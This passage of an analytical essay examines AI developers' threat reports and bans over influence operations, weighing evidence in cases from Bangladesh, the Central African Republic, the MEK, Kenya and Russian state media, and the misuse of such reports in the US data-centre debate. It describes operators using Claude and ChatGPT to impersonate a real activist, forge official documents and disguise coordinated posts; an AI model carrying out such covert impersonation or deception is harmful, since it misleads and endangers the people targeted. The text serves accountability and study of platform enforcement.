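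Deliberate abuse makes the arithmetic at the start of this section less reliable. A false positive rate of 0.5% is the risk to an average user, and it can understate the risk to a dissident when 300 government employees are working against people like them. Complaints from many accounts look like independent evidence but may all come from one office. The imitation accounts could also hurt the person they copy, since a hurried reviewer who sees a cluster of accounts with the same name and photograph might remove them all, including the real one.

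Platforms could apply the same detection methods to the accounts that file complaints. Mannocci and colleagues list reporting the same account among the actions that researchers have used to link users. If hundreds of accounts report the same dissident within an hour, and have all reported the same dissidents in the past, the platform has better grounds to investigate those accounts than the dissident. It would still have to allow for genuine communities that organise to report real abuse.

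The tactics OpenAI described targeted social media accounts, not dissidents' access to ChatGPT. But a hostile government could also send an AI developer a convincing file about an exile group. An investigator who starts from such a file should check the sender's evidence as carefully as the group's behaviour.

### The error rates that developers have not published

No AI developer appears to have published a false positive rate for its bans over influence operations. The threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not show how many accounts the companies flagged, how many their investigators cleared, or how many bans they later found to be wrong. Anthropic's election tests in April 2026 measured how its models respond to requests, not whether its investigators ban the right people. Figures on successful appeals would not give this rate either, because they leave out everyone who never appealed.

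Strong published cases don't show how often companies ban genuine campaigners, because a company naturally publishes the cases it can best support. OpenAI had good evidence against the people promoting Konstantin Rudnev, and much of Anthropic's evidence against the Iranian propaganda bodies was also good. But the company in the illustration, which banned 810 operators and 500 genuine users, could fill several reports with its ten clearest cases, and readers would have no way to know about the 500.

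Error rates from the tests on social media can't be carried over to AI developers' bans. The Telegram study measured detectors that used only public posts, whereas AI developers can read a user's instructions and may investigate for weeks before they act. Their bans could be much more accurate than those detectors, but they could also be less accurate in some languages, or for accounts that investigators reviewed quickly and never intended to write about.

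The public record therefore does not show how often AI developers ban genuine campaigners, or whether a Tigrayan volunteer who asks ChatGPT for fifty tweets runs a greater risk of a ban than an American volunteer who makes the same request. To find out, a company would need to have people who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of its bans, including those it never publicised, and then report the results by language and country.

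## Are exile groups, journalists and local campaigners being banned as influence operations?

Developers don't publish error rates, so the best evidence on who gets banned is the cases they choose to describe. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers all three groups: staff of an exiled opposition movement, people writing for state-owned news outlets, and political operators in Kenya and Bangladesh. Most of them had done something that would justify a ban whatever their cause or employer, such as impersonating a real person or forging a document. The evidence is weakest against some of those who wrote for openly state-owned outlets, because the work described is mostly ordinary editing.

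Anthropic tends to list serious misconduct alongside things honest campaigners routinely do. The table separates the two and ranks the cases from clear to contestable. The test is whether the evidence would still justify a ban if the user belonged to a well-regarded charity or newspaper.

| Case | Strongest evidence of deception | Conduct shared with honest campaigners or editors |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, invented news | The operator's admission that the audience did not know the news was fake | Partisan stories in simple language, scheduled in advance |
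| Central African Republic, radio station | Forged government documents and hidden Russian direction | A fixed editorial line, staff appraisals |
| MEK and NCRI, Iranian exiles | Impersonation of a real activist in live conversations | An altered slogan, style rules, approval by committee |
| Kenya, batches of 50 tweets | An order to make the posts look spontaneous | Bulk drafting, hashtags, a copy button |
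| Russian state media, former editor and contractor | Copy for a channel posing as independent, and stories made to look independently confirmed | Translation, rewriting, syndication |
| Russian state media, broadcast writer and Sputnik Africa account | Almost none described | Captions, headlines and posts for a named outlet |

The ranking is based on the evidence rather than the harm, so the MEK case comes third even though it probably put more people in danger than the Bangladeshi case.

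### Invented news in Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi operator worked alone from Gaibandha District and used a program called "fake_news_3.py". Each time it ran, the program prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an AI image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which would be about 100 runs. The stories accused opponents of the Awami League of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator planned to use them in livestreams for the party's rural supporters, many of whom read poorly.

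An honest party broadcaster might also want material that was "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers, and might schedule its videos a month ahead. Even the 29 accounts could have been fairly innocent, since some people open extra accounts just to get around usage limits.

The operator's remark that "no one knows the news is fake" rules out a sincere mistake. Without such evidence, false content is usually a poor reason to ban someone, because an investigator cannot easily tell a mistake from a lie.

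### A Russian-run station in Bangui

Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group created the station in 2017 and paid for it. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking user in Bangui who gave Claude topics and talking points to turn into scripts, posts and graphics that looked like the work of local journalists. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, a branch of Wagner's influence work that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023.

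Some of the user's work was ordinary newsroom management, such as setting an editorial line, scoring reporters' articles and dismissing people after repeated warnings. The contracts that Claude drafted went much further and required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". When Claude pointed out that the staff scores had a political weighting, the user renamed the criteria in neutral terms but kept using them. These terms treat reporters badly, but a party newspaper could impose similar ones without deceiving its readers.

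The station deceived listeners because it sounded Central African but a Russian operator was directing it. The user also forged communications from the Gendarmerie and the Ministry of Defence, using original design files, and asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. No journalist or campaigner has a legitimate need to forge official communications or to name people as militants so that security forces will act against them.

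This case also has outside support, because All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the station. Anthropic credits the project with independently confirming who was involved. But the project had also supplied the original tip, so its confirmation is not a separate check.

The station's reporters are a harder case than the person who managed them. The user gave Claude their articles and asked which reporters to keep. Some may have been local journalists who needed the job. Anthropic says it removed the account and "the organization behind this activity", but doesn't say whether any reporter lost access. A reporter who only used Claude to correct an article's grammar would not deserve a ban for what the employer did.

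### The MEK and the NCRI

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, usually called the MEK, is an exiled opposition movement with its main camp in Albania. Anthropic linked a group of Claude users to the MEK and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). At least four of the users worked for the NCRI's official media.

Most seriously, the operators impersonated a real activist. They had an AI agent built on Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was helping to write the replies. The operators then analysed roughly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent a made-up breaking-news headline to more than 30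 contacts.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the activist had agreed to any of this. If he had, the case would be slightly more like a politician's staff answering letters in the politician's name. It would still be indefensible, because people inside Iran were deciding how much to reveal based on how much they trusted him personally.

The operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people in Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Anthropic thinks they probably wanted to tailor their messages. Campaigns in many countries sort voters by age and politics, and an exile group might want to know who has been arrested in order to protect them, since the police may still be watching them. But a list of Iranians by politics and arrest record would endanger the people on it if the authorities obtained it. A group that cared about their safety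 would keep as little of this information as possible.

Several other findings in the case are much weaker evidence of wrongdoing:

- **The slogan.** The operators changed the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". They also used the line "Neither Shah Nor Sheikh" against monarchists and the clerical government alike. Political movements often adapt slogans, and doing so deceives nobody about who is speaking.
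- **The spokespeople.** AI-made figures who looked like ordinary Iranians promoted the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, the NCRI's president. An exile group can't safely film supporters inside Iran, so using invented faces is reasonable if it labels them. The operators deliberately hid that AI had made these ones, which could make viewers think they were seeing real supporters.
- **The missing sponsor.** A network of Instagram accounts left the MEK's name out of its first posts, so that they would read as neutral news. This is a hidden principal, and it counts against the operators more than the slogan does. A group might avoid its own name to protect readers in Iran, but that wouldn't require it to pose as an unaffiliated news source.
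- **The internal rules.** The AI agent kept lists of banned words and approved sources, and human correctors and a committee reviewed the output. Many newspapers have a style guide and a chain of editors. Far fewer would also keep instructions on avoiding detection, as these operators did.

If Anthropic had found only the slogan, the labelled avatars and the internal rules, it would have had no good reason to ban anyone. The hidden sponsor would have justified action against the people running the Instagram accounts. The impersonation justifies a ban by itself.

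It is less clear how far the MEK's leadership was responsible. Anthropic reports that the users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. It also reports that they used the same agent platform, "Viktor", and followed the same playbook, and that one of them loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for others to reuse. These findings are compatible if the users had separate Claude accounts but shared a tool. Given these findings and the notes about MEK leadership, the users were likely directed centrally. Anthropic thinks so too, but could not verify it.

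Heidarnejad (حیدرنژاد, 2026), in *گزارش آنتروپیک درباره عملیات نفوذ آنلاین منتسب به مجاهدین خلق*, a Persian-language article for Gooya News, recalls that in April 2021 Facebook removed 128 accounts, 41 Pages and 21 groups that it linked to the MEK in Albania. This history makes the attribution to the MEK more plausible, but it is no evidence against a particular employee in 2026. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it banned in the MEK case, or which user did what. Someone who only scheduled Instagram posts may have known nothing about the cloned activist.

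Neither the MEK nor the NCRI appears to have answered the findings directly. Heidarnejad wrote in mid-September that the MEK had taken no position. *Iran's Propaganda Machine Has Found a New Tool* (Kia, 2026), published on the NCRI's website in October, said that OpenAI had "exposed" an operation based in Iran. The NCRI was therefore willing to publish a developer's findings when they concerned Tehran.

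The closest thing to a defence is Aslani (2026), *Responsible Statecraft’s selective attack on Iran’s opposition conceals Tehran’s AI operations*, published on Iran News Update. The site is sympathetic to the MEK, though it is unclear whether the two are formally tied. Responding to a magazine article about the MEK's use of AI, Aslani objected that allegations against Iran's organised opposition can overshadow what the Iranian government does. That may be a fair complaint about press coverage, but it doesn't answer the charge of impersonation.

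Heidarnejad noted that Anthropic had announced no complaint against the MEK and no referral to the FBI or the US Justice Department. By contrast, RT en Español's *Irán intentó usar Claude con fines militares contra EE.UU., según Anthropic* (2026) said the company had shared information with US authorities about an Iranian user it had banned in a military case. Anthropic may still have referred the MEK case, because its general statement that it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" covers the whole report. It also doesn't say whether it warned the activist or the people in the profiles, who had the most urgent need to know.

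### Fifty tweets at a time in Kenya

Of everyone in the report, the Kenyan user most resembles the volunteer with the electricity posts. Some of the user's tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in the electricity tariff. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user had already decided on the topics and messages, and used Anthropic's model mainly to make the tweets sound human and to produce them in batches of fifty.

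Some of this would be equally useful to an honest campaign. Several batches came with a button that copied all the posts at once, much like the click-to-publish tweets that Tigrayan campaigners gave their supporters. A minister's real admirers could also use hashtags and talking points.

The case is fairly strong because the user asked for the posts to look like spontaneous grassroots comments and not like a coordinated campaign. An organiser might reasonably ask for natural prose, but this user wanted to hide that anyone had organised the posts.

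The same user also wrote for Kenyan shops under the name "Elkins Marketer", using the same method. In one promotion, every fifth post carried a link. This commercial work makes it more likely that the user wrote the political posts for an undisclosed client than as a sincere supporter. Many marketing agencies legitimately work for both shops and politicians.

The evidence about who published the tweets is weaker. Anthropic describes the network as a mix of fake accounts and, apparently, local influencers, and notes that Kenyan agencies often pay influencers to push a message. An influencer who hides such a payment misleads followers about the sponsor, much like the paid texters, but an unpaid influencer who agrees with the minister is just a supporter. Anthropic shows clusters of accounts that it calls inauthentic, but does not explain how it told them apart from the influencers.

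Anthropic also did not learn who the user or the client was. It found no evidence of government involvement and said only that the work was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. Yet it reports removing "the organization behind it" a few paragraphs after saying it had not identified the organisation responsible. The phrase may refer to the organisation's Claude account, but a reader could easily take it to mean a known political group.

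OpenAI's tip concerned someone it had acted against before. That is a good reason to look at an account but not strong evidence of deception, because OpenAI also bans some open campaigning. The ban was still probably right because of what the user had told Claude to do, but it is harder to justify calling the whole network fake.

### When the publisher is openly state-owned

The four users Anthropic banned over Russian state media had supplied material to Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, which are all openly state-owned. Anthropic has high confidence that the material reached Russian state media and that state-aligned outlets published it. This does not establish that anyone was deceived about the material's origin.

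The strongest evidence concerns a contractor who wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español. The contractor also supplied content to a Telegram channel that claimed to be independent and presented the Kremlin's views as local commentary. The channel hid its source from its readers, which would be a problem whichever government was behind it.

The case of a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova is more mixed. This user turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti. Anthropic says other outlets then repeated the stories to create "false verification loops", in which one claim appeared to have several independent sources. It also says the user spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

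The fabricated claims would justify a ban if the user knew they were false. The repetition is less conclusive, because RIA Novosti is a news agency and other publications routinely reprint agency copy, as happened with at least one of these stories. Reprinting becomes deceptive if the outlets hide the common source or pretend to have checked the story themselves. Anthropic asserts that this happened but doesn't show how the user arranged it.

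The third user, the employee who wrote tickers and voiceover scripts, worked from Russian newswires and material from the Defence Ministry and the foreign intelligence service. At least one piece went on air. This is normal work for a junior producer, but Anthropic does not say whether viewers could tell which claims came from the intelligence service. This matters because presenting the service's allegations as the broadcaster's own findings, without a caption such as "Russian intelligence alleges", would hide a source that viewers would want to know about.

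The report gives even less detail about the work for Sputnik Africa. It shows a post on the outlet's X account that matched Claude's text exactly, but describes no particular deception by the person who wrote it. If such a match were enough for a ban, press officers could be banned for using a chatbot to draft official posts.

Anthropic also gives too little context to judge the user's instruction to drop Claude's warnings about unverified claims. Language models often attach such warnings to recent events because their training data ends earlier, and an editor with two good sources would be right to delete them. The instruction is evidence of deceit only if the user had no confirmation of the claims, which an investigator would have to check.

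The same practices can be honest or covert, depending on a detail that the audience may not see:

| Practice | Ordinary editing | Covert work |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an official statement into a caption | The caption names the ministry or agency | The claim appears as the outlet's own finding |
| Removing a warning that a claim is unverified | The editor has confirmed the claim elsewhere | The editor has no confirmation |
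| Publishing a story in several outlets | Each outlet credits the original | The outlets pose as separate witnesses |
| Supplying another channel | The channel discloses the supplier | The channel claims to be independent |

This test also applies to other state-funded broadcasters. A producer at Voice of America or Germany's Deutsche Welle who used Claude to shorten a defence ministry's statement would be doing the same job as the Russian employee, and should be just as safe from a ban. A Deutsche Welle contractor who secretly wrote for a supposedly local channel in Senegal should be as liable to a ban as the one who wrote for Sputnik en Español. Anthropic's definition would allow it to apply the test the same way whichever government funds the work, but the report doesn't say whether it does so in practice.

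RT and Deutsche Welle are arguably not comparable, because a broadcaster under close state control doesn't practise journalism in the same sense as one with editorial independence. A record of covert work would also be a good reason to examine a broadcaster's staff more closely. But a ban for working at a propaganda outlet is a judgement about the employer and doesn't show that the individual deceived anyone. A company that bans people for that reason should say so.

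Sanctions might be a clearer reason for a ban. Anthropic describes the Russian outlets as sanctioned, and a company may be legally unable to serve them, however honest a particular employee is. Anthropic could ban a caption writer on those grounds without calling them part of an influence operation. The report presents all four bans as responses to influence work, so readers can't tell how much sanctions mattered.

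### Only one side of the story

The report gives only Anthropic's account of the five cases. It paraphrases most of what the users typed, quotes only short phrases, and includes no reply from anyone the company banned. News coverage doesn't necessarily include the banned users' side either. For instance, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) added comments that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence had given to other outlets, but no response from the people accused of running influence operations.

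Accused organisations sometimes reply, which can be informative. The International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank that OpenAI linked to a Russian campaign in August 2026, published an angry, unsigned statement disputing *Le Monde*'s coverage of the findings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the statement did not address why the institute's website still listed UNICEF as a partner when UNICEF had denied being one. Outsiders could check the claimed partnership without seeing any ChatGPT conversations.

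Much of the evidence in Anthropic's cases is harder to check in this way. Only the activist's contacts could confirm from the outside that someone had been writing to them in his name, and they may not know about the impersonation or may be afraid to report it. Other evidence is easier to check. Anyone can compare the Sputnik Africa post with the outlet's X account, and the station in Bangui has been on the air for years.

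A user's complaint that a developer wrongly banned them for political work is just as hard to confirm. The user can publish their prompts but could leave out the incriminating ones, and the developer may refuse to discuss an individual account. An innocent Kenyan campaigner and the user behind "Elkins Marketer" could both post fifty harmless tweets about electricity as proof of their innocence. Only someone with access to the full conversations and the accounts that published the tweets could tell which of them had been wrongly banned.

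## Can an accurate report still be used to discredit genuine opposition?

A threat report can also hurt people who have no account for the developer to ban. Once a developer shows that foreign operators have promoted a cause, opponents of the cause can treat all its supporters as foreign agents, or at least as people fooled by them. This became a real risk in the American dispute over data centres in 2026, although the accusations began before any developer published evidence.

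Many Americans don't want to live near a data centre, a facility that houses the computers used to train and run AI models and uses a great deal of electricity. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, cited a Gallup poll from March in which 71% of respondents opposed having one built in their area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

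### The accusations came first

The theory that China was behind this opposition was already circulating on 5 May, when *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) called China an "all-purpose bogeyman" in arguments against slowing down AI. Later that month, US interior secretary Doug Burgum told an industry event that the opposition was not "organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money".

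Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television programme *Shark Tank*, accused people by name while promoting Stratos, a huge data centre complex planned for Box Elder County, Utah. According to a lawsuit described in *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he made at least ten media appearances between 11 May and 3 June linking two Utah organisations to the Chinese Communist Party. He called the organisations "cells" and said his team had found them by examining IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Social media platforms don't normally show those addresses to users. FOX 13 reported that he also promised to publish a tax filing he called "irrefutable".

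Both organisations denied the charge. Gabi Finlayson, a partner at Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates, said that nobody paid the firm to make content, "let alone any foreign government". The communications director of Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive non-profit, said O'Leary had claimed that the group was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. The broadcaster NPR checked the group's tax documents for a story republished as Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years of the past decade. A return for 2024 can't show who gave money in 2026, but nothing in the group's finances supported the accusation.

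On 4 June, Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and two colleagues wrote to the FBI director and the heads of a presidential advisory council. They said there was evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns against American AI, according to WNKY's *Guthrie requests investigation of ‘campaigns working to slow American AI progress’*. E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* reported that the letter cited funding ties, overlapping messages and ideological alignment between American groups and foreign-linked actors. Groups that agree with each other can be expected to share messages, and a funding tie is weak evidence of a foreign campaign unless the funder decides what the group says.

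### What OpenAI found

OpenAI published its report six days later, on 10 June. The first group of banned users in the report, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", had prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and comic strips about rising electricity bills. X accounts that were probably fake posted this material with links to genuine news stories, several of them about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to guarantee future supply.

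The accounts deceived readers about who was speaking, but some of their content was accurate. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign to turn Americans against data centers* (2026) objected to OpenAI's description of the accounts as "claiming" that data centres raised prices, since Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267% in areas near them.

Although the posts alone would look much like those of the volunteer with fifty messages about a tariff, the rest of the users' work would not. They uploaded a report on how to set up social media accounts that platforms would not detect, and another report described building "daily life" personas on Facebook, with backup accounts. They asked for insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, which ChatGPT refused to write. They also posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a former Chinese police officer, now living in the United States,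 to criticise American policy. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

That is good evidence of a covert operation, but much weaker evidence that China's central government wanted to stop American data centres, because the report does not establish who ordered this particular work.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. Its users asked for the cartoons to show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI connected this group to X accounts whose supposed owners complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

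Neither campaign seems to have found an audience. OpenAI gave a Category One rating, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and said most of the posts it identified drew little or no visible engagement. It is unclear whether the rating, which comes at the end of the account of "Tech and Tariffs", also covers the data centre posts, but OpenAI said separately that it had found no "meaningful breakout" for those either.

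### A company investigating its own critics

OpenAI had an obvious stake in the first campaign, because it runs its products in data centres, which local opposition can delay or make more expensive. The report calls data centres "a foundation of US technological leadership" but doesn't mention that OpenAI depends on them. OpenAI should have said so, even though readers probably know it, because it was accusing others of hiding their motives.

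The conflict is sharper in the second campaign because OpenAI was a target. OpenAI said none of the X accounts complaining about leaked data appeared to have posted text from its models, so it had no prompts or work reports from the people behind those complaints and had to rely on their public behaviour.

OpenAI's evidence was reasonable but limited. One of the banned users had generated a post about American intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks, and some of the data-leak accounts reposted it. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked all the accounts that had quoted that post and judged every one inauthentic. They were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appeared to have removed them under its own rules. X's owner, Elon Musk, has competing AI businesses, so X had no obvious reason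 to help OpenAI.

The accounts were therefore probably fake, but it is less certain that the "Tech and Tariffs" users ran them, because an operator can hire accounts that also repost for other clients. A real customer who feared a leak might also complain on X, share a story about phone hacking and have hardly any followers. OpenAI says the leak claims were "entirely false", which is plausible, but a company that had failed to notice a leak would say the same. I see no sign that OpenAI mislabelled a genuine customer here. Even so, a company should require stronger evidence before calling its own critics fake than it would for critics of someone else.

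OpenAI's reasons for publishing are still fairly convincing. It argued that the campaigns showed which messages Chinese operators were testing, and that other companies and governments could use the findings to recognise later attempts. It also cited a 2022 precedent, in which a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack the mining company Lynas over a planned rare earths plant in Texas. If OpenAI had kept quiet because it was an interested party, the public would have known less about a real deception. Because OpenAI has an interest in the matter, it has reason to disclose more of the evidence and let others check it.

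Ben Nimmo, who now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters on a call that "the debate existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no signs that the operation had succeeded in interfering in it.

### What other people did with it

Some of the coverage went beyond what OpenAI had found. Bloomberg Government's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), implied that the accounts had helped cause the opposition. The article's opening said only that they had "sought to stir up" opposition.

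On the day OpenAI published its findings, Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026) released a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on the data centre debate. Cotton acknowledged that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs. But he wrote of a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party", and complained that nobody in it had faced charges under FARA, the foreign agents law. The letter draws on an earlier report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a non-profit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry, and doesn't mention OpenAI's findings.

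So it would be wrong to blame OpenAI for the accusations made up to that point. But it gave the accusers a real Chinese operation to cite, when before they had mostly had funding records and suspicion.

In the Utah case, O'Leary posted on 25 June that he had "no evidence" that China funded the two organisations or the people he had named. The plaintiffs' lawyers say he did so only after receiving a legal demand. Fox News, which had broadcast several of the interviews, apologised, but Finlayson and the Alliance's founder, Joshua Kanter, sued both O'Leary and the network on 15 July. In KPCW's *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’* (2026), Finlayson described lasting damage to her business and reputation. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said it would open the groups' funding to scrutiny.

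By September, O'Leary was arguing that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken the claims as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims as fact*). In October, Taylor Knuth, the Alliance's former executive director, also sued him (Huntsman, 2026, *Another Utah Resident Sues Kevin O’Leary*). People accused in this way can go to court, but by then they may have spent months denying that they work for a foreign government.

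### X announces 200,000 accounts

On 27 August X said it had investigated suspected Chinese influence operations and found about 200,000 fake accounts. Of these, 200, or about one in a thousand, had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". X did not name the 200 accounts or say how many people had seen their posts.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, tried to find out who had seen the posts. He searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), which cites Business Insider's reporting, he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill told Business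 Insider that "no real humans" had seen the posts.

One hashtag may not have led him to all 200 accounts, and people can read a post without clicking on anything. Even so, X's announcement had 3.2 million views within days, so far more people heard about the operation from X than from the operation's own posts.

They may also have heard about it twice. OpenAI's June report had listed the same hashtag and described the same kinds of cartoons and links. DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that she thought X had found at least part of the same network. She also noted that politicians were inflating the count from 200 accounts to 200,000. A reader who saw both announcements could easily have counted two Chinese campaigns, the second enormous, when the data centre posts probably came from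 one small campaign that had ended months before.

Several prominent people drew the larger conclusion. Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, said that China and other adversaries were running "psyop operations" to divide Americans and that "it has been working". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that the negative sentiment "started with China". The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* collected these reactions. It also quoted the publisher of the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site whose article the fake accounts had shared, who felt he had to state that the site had no relationship with the accounts and had not paid for or arranged the promotion.

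Musk's AI businesses also need data centres, as Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) pointed out, so X had much the same conflict of interest as OpenAI. X also published much less evidence, giving two numbers and some screenshots, whereas OpenAI described the operators' instructions and probable employer. DiResta observed that platforms used to let outside researchers examine what they removed, which would have settled the question of reach in August without anyone having to reconstruct it from a hashtag.

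### How much did foreign involvement matter?

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026, but little in the polls suggests that China caused this. In August 2025, a survey by the climate publication Heatmap found voters evenly divided over having a data centre near them. By May 2026, 21% were in favour and 71% were opposed. Ninety posts that nobody engaged with cannot explain a change of that size. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found 61% opposed to new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. The two surveys used different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but opposition rose in both.

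They also suggest that the accusations did not scare the public into changing its opinion. O'Leary had to shrink his project, and Utah's Senate president, who had supported it, lost a primary election in June. A national poll would not detect the damage, because it fell on particular people and groups.

In August, the writer Andy Masley reviewed the main claims of foreign influence. His review, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, concluded that the evidence for a significant Chinese effect was weak. Masley admits he is not an expert on influence operations. But he thinks the opposition to data centres is mistaken, so he had no reason to protect its reputation.

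Three organisations have made the case on the other side, and their evidence differs a good deal in kind.

The American Energy Institute reported in April that 12 American groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. Cowboy State Daily (2026) quoted its conclusion that this was "a coordinated campaign being financed by foreign donors". The money is real, but it came from Switzerland, Britain and Denmark. According to Masley, it mostly supported climate and other progressive causes over ten years or more, and much of it was given before the data centre boom. The largest donor, Hansjörg Wyss, is a Swiss citizen who has lived in Wyoming for decades. Some of his giving goes through a fund that generally does not have to name its contributors. Readers might reasonably want to know that, but it doesn't make a local branch of an environmental group a front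 for anyone.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) made a broader argument on 18 May, covering not only foreign donors but also Chinese and Russian state media and a network of American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American Marxist who lives in Shanghai. Its best point is the principle that local debate works properly only if people can see who is paying for the campaigns. But much of its evidence is that groups said similar things at similar times. It treats the 107 days between a letter from more than 230 organisations and a Senate bill as a sign of coordination, but a sympathetic senator could easily draft a bill in that time.

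The institute's second report, in June, is stronger. It covers 21 local campaigns involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small party whose leaders overlap with those of Singham's non-profits. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party trained residents to canvass and ran a petition that gathered 20,000 signatures, and the county paused permits for data centres. Masley accepts that the party made a difference there, but he found no proof in the report that Singham funds the party, which is older than Singham's network. The signatures also came from residents who could make up their own minds. If Singham were secretly directing the campaign, the party's members should disclose that, but the residents' objections would still deserve an answer.

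The third case is *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that sells protection against online threats. Masley called the report the most serious evidence he had seen. Between January and June, Alethea counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media. It also described a covert Russian operation, known as Storm-1516, that published invented stories on imitations of technology news sites. One story predicted a major earthquake at a data centre. But that data centre is in Armenia, and most of the Chinese material came openly from state media. Alethea also found Facebook groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" that were run from Bangladesh, but their anonymous owners may simply have wanted the advertising money.

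Alethea says foreign states "did not create this grievance". It argues that they pick such issues because the anger is real, and that their material could help disrupt projects and local decisions. That could happen, especially if a forged story appears just before a close vote. But Alethea has not shown a case where it has happened, and companies that fear such attacks are its potential customers.

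The sceptics' evidence also has limits. Linvill said his team had not found much, but he could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers. The fake accounts on X may have had no audience only because X removed them early. These possibilities are good reasons to keep investigating and to take down small operations before they grow, but they don't justify treating unproven influence as large.

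### Writing a report that is harder to misuse

The easiest way for a developer to make its findings harder to misrepresent is to state the operation's reach in numbers, in the title or first sentence. OpenAI said early on that it had found no meaningful breakout, but not how many accounts it had banned or how many data centre posts it had found. If it had written in June that it knew of, say, a hundred posts with almost no engagement, X's figure of 200,000 would have alarmed fewer people. Readers easily miss caveats further down. Axios, for example, called organic opposition "very real" in its article, but wrote in the headline that China was secretly fuelling it.

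The report should also distinguish the operation from the cause it used. OpenAI called the debate legitimate, which helped, but Nimmo made his clearest statement to reporters, and it does not appear in the report. OpenAI could have stated which of the operators' claims were accurate and whether it had found any link between the operators and an American campaign group. By 10 June, O'Leary had been accusing people in Utah for a month, so if the investigation had found no such link, saying so plainly would have helped them. X could have done the same for the Southern Maryland Chronicle before publishing a screenshot of its article.

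The Bitcoin Policy Institute's argument has weaknesses, but the institute told readers that it campaigns for American computing infrastructure, so they can discount its conclusions accordingly. OpenAI should have been as direct about its need for data centres, which would have taken one line. A declaration is probably not enough when the supposed operation attacks the developer itself. OpenAI's evidence about the data-leak accounts was all public, so it could have given the list of accounts to a group such as Linvill's and published only what that group could confirm.

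## Do developers mostly report operations by adversaries of the United States?

OpenAI mostly reports operations by adversaries of the United States, but Anthropic does not. Of the 22 influence operations in seven OpenAI reports, 19 came from China, Russia or Iran, compared with three of the ten in Anthropic's two reports. Neither company attributed any of these 32 operations to the US government or to American political actors.

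### How the count works

The tables below compile a tally by country from the companies' own reports, using these rules:

- The count covers OpenAI's reports of May 2024, June and October 2025, and February, June, August and October 2026, and Anthropic's of March 2025 and September 2026. It leaves out what OpenAI published between August 2024 and February 2025.
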